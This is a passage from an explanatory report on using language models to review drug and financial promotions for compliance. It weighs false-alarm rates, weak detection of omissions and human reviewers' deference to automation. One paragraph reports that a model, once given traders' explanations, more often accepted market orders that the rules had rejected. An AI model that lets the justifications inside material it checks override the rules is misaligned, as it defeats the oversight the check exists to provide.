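Of the 557 pairs that the model clears, 26 (4.7 percent) still violate a requirement, compared with 10 percent of pairs before its review. The model sends nearly half of the pairs back to people. That might be worthwhile if reviewers can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. If each false alarm takes as long as an ordinary review, the company avoids little more than half of the reading and misses a third of the violations, including those missed at the first stage.

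A draft also goes through many checks, and each can raise a false alarm. Suppose a much better model wrongly flags only 1 percent of compliant pairs. A fully compliant draft would have about a 60.5 percent chance (0.99^50) of getting through 50 independent checks without a flag, so about 39.5 percent of compliant drafts would receive at least one false flag. To keep that figure to 10 percent, the model could wrongly flag only about 0.2 percent of compliant pairs, or one in 475.

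Real checks are not fully independent. An odd phrase in a draft might set off false alarms on several similar requirements at once. Fewer drafts would then have false alarms, but the average would still be one for every two compliant drafts.

The Capital One model's false-alarm rate is 41 percent, far above 1 percent. In the researchers' test set, about ten requirements were relevant to the average draft. If the model checked each of the ten independently, it would raise at least one false alarm on more than 99 percent of compliant drafts. It may raise fewer false alarms on the other 40 or so requirements, which have little to do with the draft, but the researchers tested it only on relevant ones.

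The problem is worse when violations are very rare. After its 2023 rulings against airlines over environmental claims, the ASA monitored about 140,000 airline advertisements and found five that clearly broke the rules. A model with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,400 of them. Even if the model caught all five violations, an expert would have to dismiss about 280 false alarms for each violation found.

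### Results from larger and newer models

The Capital One results come from very small models. A model with 3 billion parameters can run on a good laptop. Purpura and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more from their method. Their study shows how such a system works and how its errors add up, but its scores are a poor guide to what a leading model could do in late 2026.

The ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025) describes a trial of a larger language model on nearly 6,000 real online advertisements for alcohol, alcohol-free drinks and related businesses such as bars. The model, which the ASA calls "state-of-the-art", examined both text and images. Its instructions included the alcohol section of the UK advertising code, examples from past rulings, and further principles that ASA experts apply.

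ASA staff reviewed every advertisement the model flagged and a sample of those it did not. They estimated that about 40 percent of the flags pointed to a possible breach and that the model had found about 65 percent of the problem advertisements. The model applied definite rules better than rules that require a subjective reading of the whole advertisement. It correctly flagged "Gentle on the Waistline" as a health claim, which the code bans for alcohol. It could also find some omissions. About 48 percent of the alcohol-free advertisements had possible problems, nearly always a missing or unclear statement of alcohol content, which is easier to detect than most omissions because it is a single required figure.

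The trial's detection rate was close to the Capital One system's 66 percent, but its false-alarm rate was much lower. The ASA judged about 4 percent of the advertisements to be likely breaches or borderline, which would be 240 of 6,000. At a detection rate of 65 percent, the model found 156 of these. If those were 40 percent of its flags, it flagged 390 advertisements, including 234 of the 5,760 compliant ones. That is a false-alarm rate of about 4 percent, a tenth of the small Capital One model's rate. These figures are rough because the ASA published only rounded estimates.

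On the same estimates, the model missed 84 problem advertisements, or 1.5 percent of those it did not flag. This does not show that the model outperformed people, even though FINRA's staff fault about 10 percent of the retail communications that principals have approved. The two figures are not comparable because the ASA's advertisements had a low violation rate before the model reviewed them, and the rules differ. The detection rate is a better measure of the model, and a reviewer that misses about one problem in three would be a weak final check.

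*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on financial rules using chatbot conversations, not promotions. The researchers used 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to define categories of violations, and three financial experts labeled 1,020 questions and answers. The experts initially agreed on 86.9 percent of the labels. After discussing the rest, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 cases they could not settle.

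Dou and colleagues scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model detects most violations and most of its flags are right. The best general-purpose model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 78.7 on users' questions but only 64.1 on the chatbots' answers, which are longer and closer to marketing copy. The team's own model, which has only 8 billion parameters but was fine-tuned on the regulations, scored 90.2 on questions and 85.4 on answers. It scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

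The small model had an advantage because Dou and colleagues produced its training examples and the test cases by the same process. The score on questions is also hard to interpret, because 73 percent of the questions were violations. If F1 here measures success at finding violations, as it usually does, a model that flagged every question would have scored 84, more than Qwen. Flagging every answer would have scored only 47, because 31 percent of the answers were violations. The result for answers is therefore better evidence that specialised training helped.

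Newer models can also depend on clues that have little to do with the rule. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four current model set-ups on detecting market manipulation in a simulated market. When the researchers removed names that hinted at each trader's role, the models' F1 scores fell by 8 to 18 points. A conventional detector trained on labelled examples did better with the same evidence.

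In another experiment, Luo and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable was more likely to accept orders that the market's rules had rejected when it was given the traders' explanations for them. Telling it to check the rules reduced the error. Market surveillance is a different task from promotional review, but the same error may occur there, because a marketing team's annotations also explain why each claim is acceptable. A company could test for this by having the model review the same drafts with and without their annotations.

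### The case for automation

Speed is the easiest benefit to demonstrate. The ASA's model could assess thousands of advertisements in minutes. Faster reading would not remove the waiting that takes up much of an MLR review, but checking promotions with a model before submission could save a round of comments and revision if it caught the unsupported claims that reviewers now send back.

Consistency is a less clear advantage. A company can give a model the same rules and examples for every brochure, whereas human reviewers change from one committee to another and bring different experience. But Turow warns that a model can give different answers to the same question. Models can also disagree with each other. Möller compared two models on 182 cases that the system had already flagged, and they agreed on 75.8 percent. After adjusting for chance, the agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.53,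 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Specialists disagree too, as the labelling for FinGuard showed, but none of these studies compared disagreement between models with disagreement between specialists on the same material.

Models may also be harder to pressure than human reviewers, who work with colleagues who want a campaign approved. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) offers some evidence on a related problem, reporting that models were better than people at recognising investment fraud and at resisting pressure from investors who wanted a favourable answer. One test case was a private fund that claimed returns of 12 percent a year for nine years without a loss, including during the 2008 financial crisis. Most promotions from established firms are less blatant, so the advantage may be smaller in ordinary review.

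The strongest argument for automation is that it can cover material nobody now reads. Virginia Foley, who runs the consultancy Compliance Forward, said at the conference Eglovitch covered that "we are drowning in ads and promotional advertising" while regulatory budgets stay flat. Buntz (2025) reports in *Why FDA's Elsa AI tool was inevitable (and just the beginning)* that the FDA receives thousands of promotional packages on Form 2253 every month. An automated scan of those filings might have found the TOBI video sooner.

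Companies also face a similar backlog after a label change. A model could check every brochure, email and website about the drug the same day and list the items that no longer match the label. If nobody would otherwise look until the next scheduled review, finding two-thirds of the outdated items immediately is a clear improvement.

People still have to review the advertisements that a model flags. In the alcohol trial, the ASA's model flagged about 6.5 percent of the advertisements. At that rate, the 60 million advertisements that the ASA scanned in 2025 would have produced about 3.9 million flags. The ASA avoids this volume by targeting its scans at particular problems, such as weight-loss injections or airlines' environmental claims, so its experts see only a small part of what the system collects.

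## Why do language models miss what has been left out?

The ASA's model found missing alcohol figures, but few omissions in promotions are as predictable as those. A reviewer usually has to work out what the page should contain before noticing that something is missing.

### Nothing to attend to

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 14 language models notice gaps in a text. Each model received an original document and a copy from which the researchers had deleted about 10 percent of the lines, and had to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests, which are proposed changes to computer code. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the pull requests.

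The three models tested found insertions much more easily than omissions. They scored at least 86 when the researchers added lines from Harry Potter to the poems and pull requests, and 57 percent lower on average when the researchers deleted lines instead.

Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to connect parts of a text. The model computes a "key" for each word or piece of a word, and a "query" for whatever it is processing. Words whose keys match the query have more influence on the result. An inserted line has keys that can match, but a deleted line leaves none in the edited copy, so the model has nothing to attend to.

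To test this idea, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted a line, and scores rose by 36 percent on average. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed the models where to look.

Newer results have overtaken some of these scores. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper about making AI evaluations easier to reproduce, includes a rerun with a later model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 99 on the poems and 100 on the numbers. On pull requests, the model scored 45 with one version of the test code and 23 with another. It listed an average of 13 and 26 lines as missing, respectively, when fewer than four were. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the top four on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are still from 2025.

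Attention therefore doesn't make it impossible for a model to detect omissions, at least when it can compare two versions of a poem line by line. Promotional reviewers rarely have a complete version to compare with. They have the approved label, a different and much longer document, and a brochure may lawfully leave most of it out.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) covers a task closer to compliance review. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, such as the words that fit a particular meaning, and had to find wrong entries and missing ones. When two entries were missing, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered them only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Yet when a list was already complete, the same models suggested about one addition on average.

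A frontier model, one of the most capable available, was more willing to add entries. On lists whose full contents the researchers knew, it detected wrong entries well above its false-alarm rate, but they could not distinguish its detection rate for omissions from its false-alarm rate. A reviewer like that would object to complete and incomplete brochures about equally often.

### Clinical notes with one planted error

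The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of the errors in these notes. Companies often check the notes with a judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges can detect omissions.

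As in promotional review, the judge compares a short document with a longer source. But a clinical note should record everything important from the consultation, whereas a brochure can be selective as long as it doesn't mislead.

To test the judges, the researchers needed notes with a known gap. They could not use existing clinicians' notes, because all 98 they audited differed materially from the transcript. Instead, they had a model extract the facts from each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the notes to match it. They then made 500 flawed copies, removing one fact from 298 and adding or altering one in the other 202. The main results cover 495 of these copies and 112 complete notes.

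All eight judges used the same model from the GPT family. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note (accuracy), while others also checked whether anything important was missing (completeness). Each judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and either judged each note once or judged it eight times and combined the answers.

Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which a judge rated the flawed note below its complete counterpart, counting a tie as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

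| Judge | Paired: added or altered content | Paired: omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight times | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy, score, once | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
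| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was much better at recognising added or altered content (0.79 to 0.94) than omissions (0.50 to 0.63). Even 0.63 overstates how useful a judge would be, because a company has only the note it is checking and no complete version to compare it with. The last two columns are closer to real use. The judge with the best paired result on omissions flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of those without.

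The same judge did far better on a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, none of which were omissions. It caught 51 percent of those errors at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. Clinical language in general therefore can't explain its poor performance on omissions.

### Why rewording and voting did not help

A judge might rate every note on a scale from good to bad and flag those below a cut-off. If complete and incomplete notes have nearly the same spread of ratings, a stricter cut-off flags more of both and a looser one flags fewer. Better instructions help only if they widen the gap between the two groups' ratings.

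Most of the changes that Fox and colleagues tried only moved the cut-off for flagging a problem. When they told the single-answer yes/no judge to check completeness as well as accuracy, detection of omissions rose from 9.6 to 40.3 percent, but false alarms rose from 8.9 to 31.8 percent. When they asked that judge for a score instead of a verdict, both rates fell, to 4.7 and 5.7 percent. Asking eight times evens out random differences between answers, but it doesn't help if all eight readings overlook the same gap.

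Explicitly telling a judge to report omissions helped a little. The judge, which the researchers' company uses in production, had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered detection from 16.4 to 13.1 percent, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6 percent. The judge wrongly objected to 12.1 percent of complete notes in all three versions.

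The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that tests a prompt, has a model analyse the mistakes and then rewrites the prompt. For the best of the eight judges, the rewritten prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes the program had not used. For another design, the rewritten prompt did 5.2 percentage points better on the notes used to choose it but 2.3 points worse on new ones. A company that tunes an automated reviewer on its past brochures could likewise adopt changes that make the reviewer worse on new ones, unless it keeps some brochures back for a final test.

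An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check them one at a time. The judge had little room to follow this instruction, because the researchers had limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned off the model's reasoning. Under those limits, it flagged 23 percent of the notes with an omission and 22 percent of the complete ones, which made the prompt seem useless.

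### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues argue that "Is anything missing?" gives a model nothing concrete to look for. A model can answer a presence check, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?", by searching the note for that allergy.

They built a pipeline that turns the search for omissions into presence checks:

1. A model reads the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per consultation. It does not see the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list.
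2. Another step removes duplicates and facts that the transcript does not support, and grades how much each remaining fact matters.
3. The judge checks whether each fact appears in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded as critical is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes that had an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete notes. It caught 39.7 percent of the omissions graded as critical.

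The researchers also retried the GEPA prompt, this time letting the model reason, so that a single call did both the listing and the checking. They ran it three times on each note and took the majority result, which flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. This method caught 58.9 percent of the critical omissions and cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. However, it returns only a score, so a person has to find the missing fact, which the pipeline identifies.

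Asking about each fact separately helped more than the list itself. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79.

Averaging the verdicts can also make omissions harder to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average and flawed notes 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. In a test on 178 notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6 percent of the omissions, while using the average caught 7.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate. A brochure could likewise score 97 out of 100 for compliance and still lack a warning.

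To see what these rates would mean in promotional review, suppose that they applied to 1,000 brochures and that 100 of them left out something important:

| Method | Omissions caught | Omissions passed | False alarms | Share of passed brochures with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8 | 92 | 59 | 10% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 25 | 75 | 24 | 8% |
| Single call with reasoning | 37 | 63 | 56 | 7% |

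Ten percent of the brochures had an omission before any check, so a pass from the ordinary judge is almost no evidence that a brochure is complete. The pipeline's flags are much more useful because about half are right, compared with one in eight of the ordinary judge's. But an automated approver using either of the better methods would still release most of the incomplete brochures.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting false additions, with a paired result of 0.66, because an invented claim does not remove anything from the list. The single call scored 0.98 on the same task. A company that relied on presence checks would also need to check claims against their sources.

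### How far the clinical results carry

Fox and colleagues had the eight judges answer without reasoning, to match the cost and speed that companies expect. When they gave an ordinary judge a large reasoning budget, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, about half the distance to the simpler pipeline's 0.79. Its results on added and altered content also improved, so a gap remained between the two kinds of error.

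A model from Google's Gemini family did better than the GPT model. When asked to score accuracy and completeness, it flagged 19 to 21 percent of the notes with an omission and only 1 to 4 percent of the complete ones. An ordinary prompt on Gemini therefore came close to the pipeline's results on the GPT model. Two of the eight designs were also rerun on Gemini, and they still did worse on omissions (0.55 and 0.68) than on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96). The researchers could not turn off Gemini's reasoning, so they don't know how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

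Because the two models performed differently, a company cannot assume its own reviewer will perform like either of them. The evidence that models do worse on omissions is stronger than the evidence for any particular detection rate.

Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. The pipeline also resembles the method they used to build the test, so the test may favour it. To check this, Fox, the lead author and a physician, read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which answer came from which, Fox agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The researchers have published the prompts, the test notes and the judges' answers, so others can check the work.

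On notes from real AI scribes, with the settings from the test, the pipeline's false-alarm rate rose from 2.7 to 22.4 percent and the single call's from 6.2 to 44.2 percent. These rates may be too high, because some notes that counted as complete probably had unrecorded gaps. With a new cut-off, the single call caught 32.2 percent of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 5.2 percent. A company that moves from planted errors to its real brochures will probably need to recalibrate too.

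Both methods missed nearly every omission when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. For example, a doctor might expect an examination result under "Examination", but the note mentions it only in the reasoning behind the diagnosis. Of 57 such cases, the pipeline caught none and the single call caught four, about as many as expected from its false-alarm rate alone.

A clinician who reads the whole note may still find the fact, so these omissions are often less serious. They can matter a great deal in drug promotion, because the FDA has repeatedly rejected the defence that the correct information appeared elsewhere in the material.

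People may not share the models' particular weakness on omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the planted errors. The task and material were different, so this is only weak evidence of how a medical reviewer would compare with a model, but it suggests that a person's detection rate on omissions can be just as low.

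### What models know about a drug's risks

The quickest way to make a list of presence checks would be to ask a model which risks a brochure for the drug should mention, but its knowledge of those risks may be incomplete.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, examined what general writing records about 574 drugs. For each drug, they took three indications (conditions it treats) and three contraindications (conditions that make it unsafe to take). Wikipedia mentioned 20 percent of the indications and 10 percent of the contraindications. Abstracts of medical research papers had a similar gap. For the same drug, the odds that either source mentioned an indication were 2.2 times the odds that it mentioned a contraindication.

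The researchers then asked five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model to pick the right condition from five options. Accuracy on indications rose from 32 percent for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 50 percent for the largest, with 14 billion. Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22 and 27 percent at every size, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

These are small models, and today's leading ones may contain far more knowledge. Rayeed and colleagues also could not inspect the models' training text, so they can show that knowledge correlates with coverage but not that one causes the other. If the link is causal, it adds a second reason for a model to overlook a missing risk, because a brochure that describes what a drug treats but not who should avoid it would look much like ordinary writing about drugs.

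FDA labels do not have this imbalance. They name 24 percent of the indications and 23 percent of the contraindications in the researchers' database. Both figures are low partly because the database lists very specific conditions, while a label may name only the broader disease. The models also used risk information well when it was given to them. Accuracy rose by 14 points on contraindications and 11 points on indications when a passage from Wikipedia or a research abstract named the right condition.

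In another test, the researchers replaced the general passage with one from the FDA label. This raised accuracy on contraindications named in the label from 40 to 56 percent. Accuracy on indications named in the label had been 84 percent with the general passage, so the change closed a little over a third of the gap between the two. When the condition was not named in the label, the label passage lowered accuracy by about five points.

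An automated reviewer should therefore work from the entire approved label. The "Contraindications" section named only 2.6 percent of the contraindications in the study. Most were in other sections, such as "Warnings and Precautions".

### The Alymsys brochure as a set of checks

Alymsys is an intravenous cancer drug. The FDA approved it as a biosimilar of Avastin, which means it is highly similar to Avastin, with no clinically meaningful differences. In an untitled letter signed on 31 March 2026, the FDA objected to a patient brochure from Amneal, which sells Alymsys. Many of the objections concerned missing information, so the brochure is a useful example for presence checks.

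The "Contraindications" section of the label that Amneal (2022) supplied with its launch information sheet consists of the word "None", so a list drawn from that section would be empty. The label's warnings and precautions section has 12 entries, including bleeding, blood clots and heart failure.

The table turns parts of the label into presence checks. The answers follow from the FDA's letter and the brochure's safety information.

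| Presence check | Label section | Correct answer for the brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it mention infusion-related reactions? | 5.9 | Yes, in a list on page 7 |
| Does it name a symptom of such a reaction, such as wheezing? | 5.9 | No |
| Does it explain that staff may slow, pause or stop the infusion after a reaction? | 2.8 | No |
| Does it mention wound-healing problems after surgery? | 5.2 | Yes, on page 5 |
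| Does it tell patients to stop the drug at least 28 days before planned surgery? | 5.2 | No |
| Does it warn of heart attacks and strokes in plain words? | 5.4 | No, page 7 has only "thromboembolic events" |
| Does it tell women who could become pregnant to use contraception until six months after the last dose? | 5.10 | No |
| Does it tell women not to breastfeed? | 8.2 | No, only to tell the doctor if they do |
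| Does it say which drugs patients with colorectal cancer must take with Alymsys? | 1.1 | Yes, in small type on page 7 |
| Does it limit the ovarian cancer use to recurrent disease that resists platinum drugs? | 1.6 | No |

Seven of the ten answers are "No", and each matches something the FDA considered missing. A reviewer with this list could send the brochure back with seven specific requests, which would be more useful to the marketing team than a low score.

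Which omissions the questions catch depends on how they are worded. The brochure passes a check for infusion-related reactions because the term appears on page 7, but it fails a check for a symptom of those reactions. The FDA complained that the safety information on that page consisted only of the headings of the warnings, so the brochure would have passed a list of questions built from those headings.

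This example shows what the checks could catch if a model answered them correctly. Anyone who writes the questions after reading the FDA's letter already knows what to ask. In a fairer test, a company would write its list of questions from the label alone and then try it on brochures whose problems it did not know. Even with a good list, the pipeline in the clinical study missed most omissions, and it never caught one when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere. The headings on page 7 could mislead a model in the same way.

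A longer list of required facts is not necessarily better. Fox and colleagues tested one system that checked about 62 facts per consultation without first removing the unimportant ones, and it flagged 98.7 percent of the complete notes. A reviewer that required every fact in the Alymsys label would likewise flag every lawful brochure, so someone has to decide which facts are essential.

Models are unreliable at judging which details are important without guidance. When two models graded the same clinical details by importance, they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement was much higher (0.66) in a later comparison that used written grading rules, though the models and many of the details were also different.

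A drug company can make a checklist more easily than a hospital can. The clinical pipeline has to make a new list for every consultation, but a drug's label changes only occasionally, so medical, legal and regulatory staff could agree on one list for each version of the label and use it for every brochure. They would also have to make sure that the system runs every check, because one that retrieves only some requirements for each draft, as the Capital One system does, may skip a requirement that the draft fails to meet.

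### What a list of facts cannot settle

Some of the FDA's objections to the Alymsys brochure concern information that the brochure included. Its early pages listed types of cancer beside matching images but did not explain that most patients must take Alymsys with other drugs. Those drugs appeared on page 7 in small, plain type. The FDA also objected that the brochure did not present risks in order of severity and used medical terms that patients were unlikely to understand.

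A company could add questions about placement, such as "Does page 4, which describes the infusion, mention infusion reactions?" That question would catch a problem that a search of the whole brochure would miss. Fox and colleagues similarly suggest separate checks for each section of a clinical note. But fair balance depends on how prominently the same brochure presents the benefits, so it can't be judged by a fixed type size or page number.

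A fact can also become important because of something else in the promotion. The company told patients in the brochure that "most side effects will resolve over time". The FDA replied that some of the drug's side effects are serious or fatal, and that 8 to 22 percent of patients in clinical studies stopped taking bevacizumab, its active ingredient, because of adverse reactions. Few companies would put that range on a list of facts that every patient brochure must contain. The reassurance made the range relevant, because a patient who reads only that reassurance may expect any side effect to pass.

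Amneal had cited an American Cancer Society page about targeted cancer drugs in general to support this claim. A reviewer who checked the page would have seen that it was not about Alymsys, but would not have learned which fact was missing.

An automated reviewer could try to handle such cases by determining, for each claim, which facts in the label would change how a patient understands it. This question is narrower than "Is anything missing?" but still open-ended, and the clinical study did not test it. The possible answers also depend on the claim, so staff could not list them all in advance.

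The net impression is even harder to turn into a list. The FDA concluded that the omissions and reassurances together presented Alymsys as safer and more effective than Avastin. Its letter quotes no sentence that compares the two drugs, and it is debatable whether a patient would make the comparison, so a model that missed this objection would not clearly be wrong. But a misleading impression, unlike an omission, often comes from words and pictures that a model can examine. A reviewer could ask the model whether a patient would conclude that Alymsys works alone or that its side effects always fade. Answering requires a judgement about how a reader would understand the promotion, and the ASA's model was weaker on rules that require this kind of judgement.

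On 24 April 2026, the FDA told Amneal that the company appeared to have addressed the violations. The FDA's letter does not describe the changes. If Amneal had only added the seven missing facts to the small type on page 7, the brochure would pass all ten checks in the table. But its early pages would still suggest that Alymsys works alone, and page 5 would still say that most side effects will go away.

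## What happens to human reviewers when a model reads first?

A company that knows its model overlooks omissions may still use it, expecting the MLR reviewers who read next to catch them. That works only if the reviewers read a promotion about as carefully after a model has passed it as they would have without the model.

### Deference and its two forms

Deference means accepting a model's verdict without enough independent checking. Researchers also call it automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. A reviewer can defer by accepting a wrong flag, or by not looking for problems where the model raised no flag.

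*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits Mosier and colleagues with naming automation bias. They called these two mistakes commission errors and omission errors. The names refer to the person's mistake, not to the type of violation. A reviewer who overlooks a false claim because the model did not flag it has made an omission error.

Suppose a model wrongly flags a claim in the Arbitraer brochure as unsupported. A reviewer who defers to the model will delete a lawful claim, but the flag points to a specific sentence, and anyone who opens the cited trial can see that the model is wrong. Now suppose the model passes a version that never mentions drowsiness. Nothing in the brochure or the model's report points to the omission, so the reviewer has to think of the missing warning unprompted, just after the model has reported no problems.

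Reviewers who defer to a model may accept its mistaken flags or fail to look for omissions it missed. The second does more harm, because an incomplete brochure reaches patients, while the company loses only a selling point when it deletes a lawful claim. Models also tend to be worse at finding omissions than false statements, so the violations they leave for people to find will often be omissions.

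### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Suppose a model catches 74 percent of violations, as the Capital One model did in its test, and a person working alone catches 70 percent. Suppose also that the person acts on every correct flag. If the person's misses are independent of the model's, the person catches 70 percent of the violations the model missed, and about 8 percent of all violations get through (0.26 × 0.30). If the person is less careful because the model has approved the material, and catches only 30 percent of the violations it missed, about 18 percent get through (0.26 × 0.70).

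Even 18 percent is better than the 30 percent the person would miss alone. With a model this good, a person who never looked beyond the flags would still let through only 26 percent. Deferring to the model loses much of the benefit of having two reviewers, but the company is no worse off than before it bought the model.

This changes with a weaker model. In the clinical test by Fox and colleagues, the pipeline that checked notes fact by fact caught about 25 percent of omissions. The table uses that figure for the weaker model and keeps the human reviewer the same.

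| Model's detection rate | Share the person catches of what the model passed | Violations that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 70% (of everything) | 30% |
| 74% | 70% | 8% |
| 74% | 30% | 18% |
| 74% | 0% | 26% |
| 25% | 70% | 23% |
| 25% | 60% | 30% |
| 25% | 30% | 53% |

With the weaker model, the reviewer must catch 60 percent of the omissions it misses to do as well as they would alone. If they catch only 30 percent, more than half of all omissions get through, and the company would have done better without the model. The same model could therefore improve a company's record on false claims and worsen it on omissions.

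Reviewers who read after a model may catch few violations because they defer to it, or because it has already caught the easy ones and left those that anybody would find difficult. To tell which, a company would have to give some reviewers the model's verdict and others the same brochures without it. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) likewise argues for measuring how often the person and the system together detect a problem, and how far their errors coincide. It predicts that when AI serves as an adviser, its errors will be largely unrelated to lapses in human attention. An experiment with software developers gives some reason to doubt that.

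### Reviewers who look where the model points

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied code review, which is much like promotional review in that a person reads someone else's work and lists its problems. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and recruited 29 software developers, 28 of them working professionals. The developers did some of the 72 reviews from scratch and started the others from a review written by GPT-4.

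GPT-4 identified an average of 42 percent of the planted problems. Developers who started from its reviews finished with a median of 50 percent, the same as those who had no help. If the assisted developers had also found half of what GPT-4 missed, the total would have been about 71 percent. This estimate is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but the researchers also modeled the odds of finding a planted problem and found no difference between the two groups.

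On the same rough figures, the assisted developers found only about one in seven of the problems GPT-4 had missed. They concentrated on the lines it had commented on. Across all the programs, unaided reviewers commented on 484 different lines, and those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371. The assisted developers reported more problems overall, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They did not save time either. Their reviews averaged 56 minutes, compared with 42 without help, though this difference was not statistically significant.

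In a third version of the task, developers received a supposedly automated review that named every planted problem. They usually kept all of it, and their final reviews were typically complete. So the developers were willing to use good flags, and reviews fell short because of problems the flags left out. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably name more of the problems. That would increase the number in the final review, but the experiment gives little reason to expect people to find the ones the model misses.

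*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely what people do after work passes a check. Its 36 participants, whose programming skills ranged from beginner to advanced, each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. Automated checks reported whether the agent's code passed. In two tasks, the code was wrong but passed. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

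Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. Even advanced programmers fixed only 57 percent of the defects, compared with 17 percent for beginners.

The experiment had no condition without the automated checks, so it can't show how many more defects people would have found if nothing had told them the code passed. But it does show that a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a check was thorough. An MLR committee's sign-off records only that three people were satisfied with a brochure, and it would look the same whether they had searched for missing warnings themselves or trusted the model to do it.

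### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Most of the experiments with professionals come from medicine and test the other form of deference, accepting wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

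Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent and those with the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. The physicians did not have to use the recommendations, and all had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The training did not prevent the flawed recommendations from lowering their scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

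People do resist some bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 736 dermatology questions in total. They then saw an AI assistant's answers with sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. On the 48 occasions when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65 percent).

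The physicians were far from blindly accepting the assistant's answers, but they would have scored higher if they had always accepted them. The published counts imply that the assistant was right about 88 percent of the time. The physicians' own judgement prevented some errors but introduced more.

A trial of diagnostic reasoning had a similar result. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 US physicians on difficult cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Physicians scored 75 percent with ordinary reference works and 82 to 85 percent with the model. The model alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

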